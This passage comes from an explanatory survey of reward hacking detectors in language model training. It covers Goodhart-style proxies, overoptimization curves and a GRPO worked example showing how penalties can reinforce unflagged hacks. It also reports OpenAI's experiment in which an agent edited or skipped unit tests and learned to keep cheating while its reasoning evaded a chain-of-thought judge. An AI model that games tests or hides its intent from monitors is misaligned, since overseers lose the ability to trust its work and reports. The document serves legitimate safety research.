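The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 in the original example and 2/5 + 2/5 in the modified one. Kleinberg and Raghavan generalize this to any number of activities and scores. If the student can swap the desired effort for something that gives equal or better scores in less time, no rule that rewards higher scores will produce that effort. If no such swap exists, a weighted sum of the scores is enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies the same question for pass/fail decisions and for people who don't fully understand the rule.

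In reinforcement learning, the task's tests and the detector's verdict resemble the two pieces of graded work. A real solution does well on both, while an obvious hack passes the tests but gets flagged. λ sets the relative weight of the two, and a suitable λ can make the real solution earn the higher reward even when hacking is the easier way to pass the tests. But if the policy can find a hack that passes the tests and avoids being flagged more easily than it can solve the problem, changing λ won't help. The comparison is loose because a policy has no budget of hours. The nearest equivalent is how reliably it can produce each kind of response.

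### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

The teacher in this example knows exactly how each activity affects each score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that anyone designing a rule to improve people needs some knowledge of this kind. They imagine a software company that prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has improved the applicants. But if good engineers just happen to contribute more, the company learns nothing from the extra contributions. Skill and contributions are correlated in both cases, so the same data could fit either.

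They define the improvement that a classifier f produces as

I(f) = average true quality after people respond to f − average true quality before

A classifier encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average value of the outcome it predicts, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues prove that if a method could find a classifier that encourages improvement whenever one exists, it could also be used to discover which variables cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as causal discovery, which generally requires experiments or strong assumptions as well as data.

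It would be convenient if a developer could simply avoid signals that don't cause the quality of interest. But Miller and colleagues give an example in which such a signal works. In terms of the job applicants, let practice raise skill and let skill raise the number of contributions, while the company looks only at contributions. Applicants can change their practice by a and their contributions by b, at a cost of

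½ (p·a² + 2q·a·b + s·b²), where ps − q² = 1

The best response is a = −q and b = p, so skill changes by −q. The sign of q describes how the two changes interact:

| p and s | q | Change in practice | Change in contributions | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 1.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

All three rows use the same classifier, but a company that rewards contributions gets better engineers when practice makes contributing easier (q is negative) and worse ones when practice and contributing compete for time (q is positive).

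A reward hacking detector usually responds to a symptom of hacking, such as suspicious wording or a pattern of activations. Penalizing the symptom can still produce an honest policy if removing the hacking is the easiest way to remove the symptom. If changing the symptom alone is easier, the policy learns to evade the detector. The detector's accuracy on existing rollouts doesn't show which is easier, just as a correlation between skill and contributions doesn't show whether rewarding contributions will increase skill. A developer can find out by training against the detector and measuring hacking independently, which amounts to a causal experiment.

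### When a penalty makes honesty pay

None of these papers gives a condition for penalties in reinforcement learning, but a simple model of the same kind does. It puts the earlier comparison between hacks and honest attempts in the run_tests() environment into general form. Let a hack earn an average task reward of G and an honest attempt H. Let r be the detector's recall, f its false positive rate and w the penalty for each flag. A hack is then worth G − w·r on average and an honest attempt H − w·f, so the honest attempt is worth more when

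**w(r − f) > G − H**

The left-hand side is the average extra penalty for a hack, and the right-hand side is the incentive to hack. If recall is no higher than the false positive rate, no penalty, however large, removes that incentive.

The risk of collapse into useless answers also puts an upper limit on w. If a useless answer earns nothing and never triggers the detector, the honest attempt beats it only if H − w·f > 0, so w must stay below H/f. A penalty can meet both requirements only if

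r / f > G / H

If a hack earns 2.5 times as much as an honest attempt, the detector has to flag hacks more than 2.5 times as often as honest attempts. The table uses G = 1, H = 0.4 and f = 10%, so w must be below 4.

| Recall | Penalty must exceed | Can a penalty work? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 3 | Yes, but only between 3 and 4 |
| 20% | 6 | No, useless answers win first |
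| 10% | no penalty is enough | No |

The model assumes that training moves the policy towards whichever response has the highest average reward. Real training compares rollouts within small groups and may never reach that response. The model also holds all four rates and rewards fixed. In practice, H rises as the policy improves at the task, which makes honesty easier to reward, and the detector's error rates can change with the policy. The model leaves out KL regularisation and treats a flag as equally likely on easy and hard problems. Its most doubtful assumption is that there is only one way to hack.

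### The lowest recall within reach

A detector's recall is an average over the hacks the developer tested it on. The detector might catch nearly all hacks of one style and very few of another. Training changes the mixture of styles by strengthening the one that earns the most reward.

Let the policy have several styles of hacking. Style i has recall rᵢ and costs kᵢ in task reward, perhaps because a disguised hack sometimes fails to fool the grader. It is worth G − kᵢ − w·rᵢ on average. An honest attempt has to beat every style that the policy can produce, so the condition becomes

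**w(rᵢ − f) + kᵢ > G − H, for every style i within reach**

If disguising a hack reduces the policy's reward by the same amount in every style, only the style with the lowest detector recall matters. Otherwise, the policy gains from lower recall but loses some reward to the disguise. Similarly, in the equilibrium game, a defender who guarded only against the large attack pushed the attacker to the small one.

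Suppose that before training 90% of hacks are open, with a recall of 90%, and 10% are disguised, with a recall of 20%. The average recall is 83%. With the same G, H and f as before, the simple condition suggests that any penalty above 0.82 is enough. At w = 1, an honest attempt is worth 0.3 and an open hack only 0.1. The value of a disguised hack depends on what the disguise costs:

| Cost of the disguise | Value of a disguised hack at w = 1 | Penalty needed for honesty to beat both styles |
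|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | More than 5, which is above the limit of 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | More than 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | More than 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | More than 0.75 |

When disguising a hack lowers its payoff only slightly, the penalty that looked sufficient makes the disguised hack the best response by a wide margin. Training then shifts the policy towards disguised hacks, and the unchanged detector's recall falls from 83% to 20%. When the disguise lowers the payoff by 0.7, a disguised hack is worth less than an honest attempt even without a penalty, so the developer only has to deter open hacks.

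A larger penalty doesn't always help. If the detector flags one style of hack less often than it flags honest work, every increase in w lowers the average reward for honest work more than for that style of hack. Only what the policy loses by disguising the hack can then keep it from hacking.

Whether a response is within reach depends on what the policy samples. In a run as large as Wong and colleagues', a style that makes up one rollout in 1,000 would appear about 100 times, while one that makes up one in ten million would probably never appear. But more responses can come within reach during training, because reinforcing one response also makes similar ones more likely. If the penalty removes undisguised hacking before the policy learns to hide it well, training may settle on honest solutions even though a hack would earn more reward.

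Under the model, a detector that is moderately good at catching every style is better than one that is excellent on average but misses one style. The model also gives a reason to combine detectors. Suppose detector A catches 90% of one style and 10% of another, detector B does the reverse, and each flags 10% of honest work. With A alone, the policy can switch to the style that A mostly misses, and if it loses nothing by switching, no penalty will deter it. If the developer picks A or B at random for each rollout, each style is caught 50% of the time, and a penalty between 1.5 and 4 works. If the detectors err independently, flagging a rollout when either one fires would catch 91% of each style, but would also flag 19% of honest work. Neither combination helps against a style that both detectors miss.

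## Learned rewards and how a penalty can teach evasion, 2016 to 2024

In the game models, a spammer or a student works out the best response to a rule, whereas a training algorithm only samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Between 2016 and 2024, AI safety researchers studied what this process does when the score is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Most of this work was about rewards in general, but it also applies to rewards that include a detector.

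### Rewards that stop tracking the task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed reward hacking as one of five research problems. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that correlates with success may stop doing so once it becomes the target.

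Amodei and colleagues expected learned rewards to be vulnerable too. A neural network that evaluates complicated behavior may score some unusual behavior far too highly, and training can find that behavior. As one remedy, they suggested the trip wire, a loophole that developers plant and monitor. If the agent uses the loophole, the developers stop it. A trip wire is a detector whose output never enters the reward. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm.

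Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can be certain that a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, is safe to optimize. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Training that moves the policy from π to π′ improves the score but worsens the real result.

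Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worth less. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. But if the robot may act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

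Skalse and colleagues prove that, when stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A language model is a stochastic policy, so the combined reward R − λ · D is almost certain to be hackable in this sense.

However, the theorem doesn't show that training will move between the two policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, but by 2026 Wong and colleagues could list examples from several frontier models, including using the test data to cheat on machine learning tasks.

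*Correlated Proxies* (2024) loosened the earlier definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behavior. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, which suits language models because they are already capable when reinforcement learning starts. However, the definition can fail to cover a policy that hacks often and still solves slightly more problems than the base policy.

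### Reward hacking as an anomaly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game. For five of the nine, larger models earned less true reward, and in four of those the behavior changed abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the aim was short commutes but the reward was average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger models parked it on the ramp so the other cars never had to slow down.

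An abrupt change gives little warning, so Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly detection task. Given a trusted, human-checked policy, the detector must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. Their baseline detectors measured how much the two policies' action choices differed. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

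| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID response, political cost ignored | 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

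Neither detector worked everywhere, and there were too few policies for the exact figures to mean much. Pan and colleagues also suggested adding a detector to the training objective to remove the unwanted behavior. They warned that the policy would then optimize against the detector, so the detector would have to be adversarially robust, but they didn't test this. Penalizing distance from a trusted policy would have worked much like KL regularisation. The later experiments on language models mostly use detectors that evaluate single rollouts.

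### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can push a reward model's score before the real results get worse. Reward models learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

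They then optimized a policy against a proxy's score alone and used the gold model to check the result. They did this in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

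Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of KL regularisation.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve gives:

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

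The proxy's score keeps rising over this range, so a developer who saw only that score would not know when to stop. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

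Gao and colleagues separate two kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is real and the true reward keeps rising. Such noise can't explain why the true reward falls, which they attribute mainly to errors that grow as the policy leaves the range of the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

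Later research extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

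√min(log M, K)

A budget much above log M risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add only about 2.3 to the useful KL budget.

### What the curves imply for a detector

A detector in the reward is a learned proxy for the absence of cheating. If it behaves like Gao and colleagues' reward models, penalizing its alarms will reduce real cheating at first, but later will mostly reduce alarms. A short trial run could end before this turning point and look like a success. A larger detector trained on more data should postpone the turning point, but a fixed detector would still have one.

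Replacing the reward model with a newly trained one during policy training should also help. If a developer does this k times, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add together. The prediction fits the experience of email providers, who did better with filters they kept retraining.

The comparison with detectors has limits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was the whole reward, whereas a detector's penalty works against a task reward that rises when a hack succeeds. Their curves are also smooth, while some of Pan and colleagues' agents changed their behavior abruptly. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and expected that their laws might break down for models that could. Today's models are far more capable, so the curves are better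 evidence that overoptimization happens than of when it will happen.

### One training step with an unflagged hack

A single update shows how a penalty can reinforce evasion. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) defines as

advantage = the rollout's reward − the group's average reward

The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the change in the model's weights that would make that rollout more likely, and adds up the results.

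For example, three of eight rollouts for one problem in the run_tests() environment might be hacks. If the detector flags two of them and no honest work, and each flag carries a penalty of 3, the average reward is 13 ÷ 8 = 1.625.

| Rollouts | Reward of each | Advantage of each | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes | 3.5 | +1.875 | +3.75 |
| 3 honest failures | 0.5 | −1.125 | −3.375 |
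| 2 flagged hacks | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | −1.125 | −2.25 |
| 1 unflagged hack | 3.5 | +1.875 | +1.875 |

The unflagged hack gets the same advantage as an honest pass. Penalizing the other two hacks lowers the average, which raises the unflagged hack's advantage. Without a detector, all three hacks would earn 3.5, the average would be 2.375, and each hack would have an advantage of only +1.125.

Doubling the penalty doesn't separate the unflagged hack from the honest passes either. The flagged hacks earn −2.5, the average falls to 0.875, and the honest passes and the unflagged hack all get an advantage of +2.625. The standard algorithm also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this rescales them all equally. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Whatever made the detector miss the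 hack, such as a reassuring comment in the code, therefore gets as much credit as the hack.

The policy can learn to evade the detector without knowing about it or intending to deceive it, because the training update uses only rewards and probabilities.

Yet the same step can reduce hacking. The three hacks earn an average of 1.5 and the five honest attempts an average of 1.7, so the penalty meets the deterrence condition. If nothing in the text or the model's activations distinguishes the unflagged hack from the flagged ones, training can't reinforce it separately. Because the advantages of the three hacks sum to −0.375, hacking as a whole then becomes slightly rarer. When the detector's misses follow a pattern, training can reinforce the hacks that fit it; otherwise, the misses only weaken the penalty.

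### How often each behavior appears

The example has two honest passes for every unflagged hack, so honest work gets twice as much reinforcement. A harder problem may have no honest passes. If the group contains five honest failures, two flagged hacks and one unflagged hack, the average reward is 0.875 and training reinforces only the unflagged hack, which gets an advantage of +2.625.

This may partly explain why easier problems reduce hacking. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, so that the untrained model solved 49% instead of 20%, the share of runs without a detector that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

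Well-hidden hacks may also be too rare for training to find. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that the hacks in its coding experiment were often lazy and obvious, and that cleverer ones almost never appeared. But a developer can't easily confirm this in advance. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* estimates how likely a model is to produce an exploit while exploits are still rare. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on exploits, then has the original model continue from the copy's reasoning. Early in training, these estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

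### How well a behavior carries over

All of a model's responses depend on the same weights, so an update on one problem also changes its behavior on others. An honest solution for finding the median of two lists may teach the policy little about scheduling meetings, but a test function that checks nothing works equally well on both problems. Even when a hack and an honest solution receive equal advantages, the policy can therefore learn much more about hacking than about solving problems.

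How far hacking spreads depends on the model and the loophole. EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly on its test bed unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Fine-tuning experiments suggested that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carry hacking over to new problems much more readily. Wong and colleagues' model, also a Qwen model, learned to hack nearly everywhere, but the same exploit worked on every problem, while EleutherAI's test bed has 26 kinds of exploit.

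Carry-over can also help the developer. If penalizing obvious hacks makes the model less likely to redefine the test function in any form, disguised versions become rarer too.

### How far KL regularisation lets the policy move

For a given problem, the policy that exactly maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence has a simple form. Here β is again the weight of KL regularisation, and the probability of a response y is proportional to

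π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to y. If an unflagged hack and an honest pass earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Their ratio stays what it was in the reference model.

The starting probabilities in this example are invented. The reference model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 0.01% of the time. On each problem, it produces an unflagged hack 0.1% of the time. A correct solution or an unflagged hack earns a reward of 3.5, and a failure earns 0.5.

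| Problem | β | Honest passes | Unflagged hacks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 83% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Easy | 0.001 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Hard | 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |
| Hard | 0.001 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

On the easy problem, the optimal policy mostly does honest work whether the KL term is weak or strong. On the hard problem, it mostly hacks when the term is weak. A strong term prevents this mainly by keeping the policy at its original failure rate, and it also prevents some honest progress on the easy problem. In actual training, one set of weights has to fit both problems and the policy may never reach this optimum, so a hack learned on hard problems can also replace honest work on easy ones.

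Gao and colleagues found that KL regularisation made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping the run early, but didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that KL regularization can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the reference model gives one response in a million that is mistakenly scored 10,000. A policy that gives such responses once in a thousand raises its average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006, while hardly changing its behavior. The two reward models they tested showed no clear sign of such errors. Combining a detector score between 0 and 1 with a capped task reward rules out this failure. It doesn't rule out ordinary hacking, which doesn't depend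 on enormous rewards, since the unflagged hack in the example earns no more than an honest pass.

### Yudkowsky's argument about detectors of thoughts

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues in item 27 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, and so optimizes against interpretability.

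The worked step supports the first claim, since a single update reinforces both the honest passes and the unflagged hack. But "partly" doesn't specify how much of the reinforcement goes to each. If disguised hacks are rare and honest solutions are common, nearly all of it may go to the honest solutions. Yudkowsky was thinking of systems that consider options people cannot check, which would presumably have many more undetected options than a small model solving LeetCode problems.

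The second claim is that a low alarm rate is weaker evidence of honesty after training against the detector than before it, because alarms become less frequent whether the policy becomes honest or learns to evade the detector. This holds even when the policy has become honest.

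## OpenAI's experiment with penalising flagged reasoning, March 2025

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first measured how much cheating an LLM judge could catch by reading a model's chain of thought, then made the judge's verdict part of the reward. Training roughly followed the pattern of the reward model experiments, with real improvement first and evasion later. The model kept cheating while its reasoning looked innocent, which they called obfuscated reward hacking.

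### What the judge caught before it entered the reward

The researchers monitored OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, a reasoning model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It was still in training, and its tasks were to add features to a code repository so that all the unit tests passed. They used GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer, as the judge. They asked it whether a "student" had edited the tests, skipped them or hard-coded answers, using the first prompt they tried.

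During the run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing framework skip the tests. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find them with a simple text search and check the judges against the results.

| Judge | What it reads | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
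|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

The precision figures are probably too low. The judges looked for any kind of cheating, but the text search could detect only two kinds, so it counted every other real hack as a false alarm.

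The 95% recall needs more caution because it covers only two crude, widespread hacks that people could identify afterwards, and it can't include hacks that nobody noticed. The researchers say they found few hacks that the judge had missed, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They also found judges of this kind less effective against simple hacks that fool a reward model with special formatting or trigger phrases. In the two failures they publish, the judge identified the hack but classed it as acceptable, in one case because the model had also written some working code.

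The judge caught the test-skipping hack before the human team did. It also flagged rarer hacks that worked on only one problem, such as decompiling a copy of the reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake. The team then fixed the bugs that made the two widespread hacks possible, and the hacking rate dropped quickly without any penalty.

Baker and colleagues give a reason to expect models to be this open about hacking. Language models learn from human text, where a remark about skipping the tests is more likely to come before skipping them than before a careful repair. Writing the remark therefore makes the hack more likely, and when the hack earns a reward, training reinforces the remark as well. A penalty that removes the remark should also remove the hack if the hack depends on it, but may remove only the remark if the model can hack equally well without writing anything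 down.

The 95% figure does not apply to newer models. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

### Putting the judge into the reward

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced reasoning model in the same coding environments. The agent starts with a small codebase in which some tests fail, and it earns its reward by making all of them pass. It can modify the tests and the testing framework, although the prompt tells it not to.

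The most common form of cheating, editing the tests, is easy to measure. A rollout counts as cheating if it passes all the tests as the agent left them but fails at least one when the researchers undo the agent's changes. The measure misses other exploits, such as hard-coding the expected answers, so it gives a lower bound on cheating. The researchers read samples and found that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

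OpenAI first trained a baseline agent without a judge in the reward, and it cheated more as training went on. A GPT-4o judge that read only the agent's reasoning caught almost all of this cheating by halfway through the run. The judge stayed the same, but its recall rose because the agent stated its plans more openly. Some of the early cheating must therefore have lacked a clear statement of intent, and penalising flagged reasoning could reinforce that kind of cheating.

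A second agent then trained with the judge in its reward. To earn the reward, a rollout had to pass the tests and also avoid triggering the judge, which again saw only the reasoning. If we count success as 1 and everything else as 0, this amounts to

combined reward = R × (1 − D)

where R is 1 if the tests pass and D is 1 if the judge flags the reasoning. A flagged hack then earns the same as a failed attempt, whereas the subtracted penalty R − λ · D can push it lower. The multiplied form gives useless answers no advantage over flagged work, so it avoids one cause of collapse. But it has no λ for the developer to raise if the deterrent proves too weak.

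Suppose a hack always passes the tests, and an honest attempt solves the task with probability s. With recall r and false positive rate f, honesty earns more on average when

s × (1 − f) > 1 − r

With a false positive rate of 5%, the requirement looks like this:

| Recall on hacks | Honest success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 10% | 95% |

When the judge catches nearly every hack, even an agent that is weak at programming earns more reward on average by attempting the task honestly. If the agent finds a way of hacking that the judge seldom flags, an honest attempt earns more only on tasks that the agent can almost always solve.

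### More honest solutions and hidden cheating

Throughout training, the penalized agent solved more tasks without cheating than the baseline did, and it cheated less overall. However, it still learned to cheat at a significant rate, and the judge's recall on this cheating fell to near zero.

OpenAI's summary emphasizes that penalizing "bad thoughts" does not stop most misbehavior and makes models hide their intent. The penalty did produce a better agent by the independent measure, but it removed the developer's means of detecting the cheating that remained. Someone who had only the judge would have seen many flags for the baseline agent and hardly any for the penalized one, and would have overestimated the difference between them. The paper compares one penalized agent with one baseline, so it doesn't show how much the outcome varies from run to run.

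OpenAI published an excerpt from each agent's reasoning. The baseline agent wrote that it would skip all the tests, and then did so. The penalized agent discussed several possible causes of a bug at length, mentioned near the end that it might adapt the test, and replaced the test's only check with a line that does nothing.

Readers disagreed about what such reasoning shows. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), one commenter first suspected a secret code, partly because of an odd word choice, but later withdrew most of this. The reasoning reads as a coherent attempt to diagnose the bug, and only a few words of it concern the decision to change the test. Another reader had pointed out that the hack is simple enough for a model to carry out without any reasoning.

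The agent may therefore have had no intent to hide. Training may have favored rollouts that edit the test without first discussing it, and the phrase "hide their intent" suggests more planning than the experiment can establish. The judge fails under both explanations, but they make different predictions about complicated hacks, which a model may be unable to carry out without working through them in writing. Baker and colleagues agree that such hacks may be much harder to combine with innocent reasoning.

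The OpenAI researchers don't expect this protection to last. Larger models do more computation for each token, so they may need to write down less of their reasoning. Other researchers have already trained models to do internally some of the work they used to write out. With enough training, a model might develop a written language that the judge can't read.

### Filtering with the same judge

Baker and colleagues also tested the judge as a filter on finished agents. For each problem, an agent wrote up to 32 solutions, stopping when the judge accepted one. They ran this test on the baseline and penalized agents at different stages of training.

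Early in training, the penalized agent did better than the baseline even with the filter in place, because it produced more genuine solutions and the two agents' accepted solutions contained cheating at the same rate. About a quarter of the way through training, this rate began to rise quickly for the penalized agent but stayed low for the filtered baseline. By the middle of training, the baseline often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts, while the penalized agent always produced one.

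The filtered baseline mostly fails by giving no answer, and an example with invented numbers helps show why. Suppose the judge catches 99% of cheating attempts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If h is the share of attempts that cheat, an attempt has an h × 0.01 chance of cheating and being accepted, and a (1 − h) × 0.95 chance of being honest and accepted.

| Share of attempts that cheat | Judge rejects all 32 | First accepted attempt cheats | First accepted attempt is honest |
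|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 99% | 53% | 24% | 23% |

As the agent cheats more, the filter leaves the user without an answer more often, which at least shows that something is wrong. The filter still lets through cheating that the judge misses, but it doesn't make that cheating more common in the agent, as training does when such cheating is easier to learn or earns more reward than honest work. The penalized agent had already learned to produce attempts that pass the judge, so the filter made virtually no difference to its results.

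The filter uses more compute, since it may need 32 attempts to do what a penalized agent does in one. The results suggest that developers could use less by training with the penalty and stopping before the agent learns to evade it. The researchers say they could do this if they had a general measure of cheating, and would get a more capable agent that was equally safe. In their experiment, they could see when the agent began to evade the penalty only because they could undo its changes to the tests. They couldn't tell a developer without such a measure when to stop, because evasion starting a quarter of the way through one run doesn't show when it would start in another.

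### Would a judge that saw the actions have worked?

Josh Levy, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, objected that the agent needed more supervision. The judge saw the agent's thoughts but not its edits, so the agent could either solve the task or keep the hack and stop mentioning it, and the second was easier. Levy thought a judge that also saw the edits would almost certainly have pushed the agent towards honest work. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) cites this objection in support of its tentative case for using more detectors in training.

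Baker and colleagues deliberately hid the actions from the judge to isolate the effect of penalising flagged reasoning. They acknowledge that it would be more natural to show the judge everything, as they did when it monitored the frontier model, and that hacks this simple could succeed only because the judge did not see the edits.

So Levy may well be right about this environment. A judge that saw the agent's actions could hardly miss an edit that empties a test, so the agent would have needed a subtler hack and might have found honest solutions easier to learn. The experiment can't settle this, because in no run did the judge see both the reasoning and the actions.

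The frontier model results make it doubtful that showing the judge more would be enough in general. Once a model's reasoning no longer reveals its plans, a judge that reads everything has little advantage over one that reads only the actions. The action-only judge caught 60% of the two widespread hacks, and only 40% of the early exits. By the earlier condition, with the same 5% false positive rate, honesty would earn more expected reward than hacking only on tasks that the agent solves at least 42% of the time, or 63% if it can use the early exit. These figures come from a different model, which had not been under pressure to hide its hacks from a judge, so training might lower the recall further. Wong and colleagues' judge, which saw everything the policy wrote, also lost much of its accuracy.

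Levy also doubted that watching actions would always work, since an action may be just a choice at the end of a long argument, with nothing for a judge to check. He thought training should aim to make the reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, and that this experiment may have made it less faithful.

Kokotajlo attributed the problem to combining feedback on results with feedback on reasoning. Rewarding results alone produces a lot of hacking, but people can see it in the reasoning. Feedback on the reasoning alone gives a model little reason to disguise anything, though Kokotajlo expected it to produce less capable models. Baker and colleagues' reward used both. The tests rewarded successful hacks and the judge penalised mentioning them, so a model could pass the tests and avoid the penalty by hacking without mentioning it.

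### OpenAI's recommendation and the "most forbidden technique"

OpenAI recommended "against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models" and in favor of "leaving CoTs unrestricted for monitoring" until such pressure is better understood. Its researchers left open the use of light pressure, which had improved the agent in their own experiment, but urged extreme caution.

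Following the advice has drawbacks, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. A developer may have to accept a slightly less capable model or pay for longer reasoning, since pressure to shorten the reasoning could also remove information the judge needs. Companies that want to show users the reasoning also have a reason to train it, because raw reasoning may contain material that breaks their usage policies. OpenAI suggested having a separate model write a summary for users, so that the original reasoning can stay unchanged.

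In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a stricter rule, that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model arrived at it or on what any interpretability technique reveals about that process. His reason was that developers use these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

| | OpenAI | Mowshowitz |
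|---|---|---|
| What developers should leave alone | The chain of thought | The chain of thought and anything else that reveals how the model works, including its activations |
| How much pressure is too much | Strong pressure | Any pressure |
| Indirect pressure | Needs further study | Counts as pressure and accumulates |
| How long the advice holds | Until researchers understand the risks better | Permanently |

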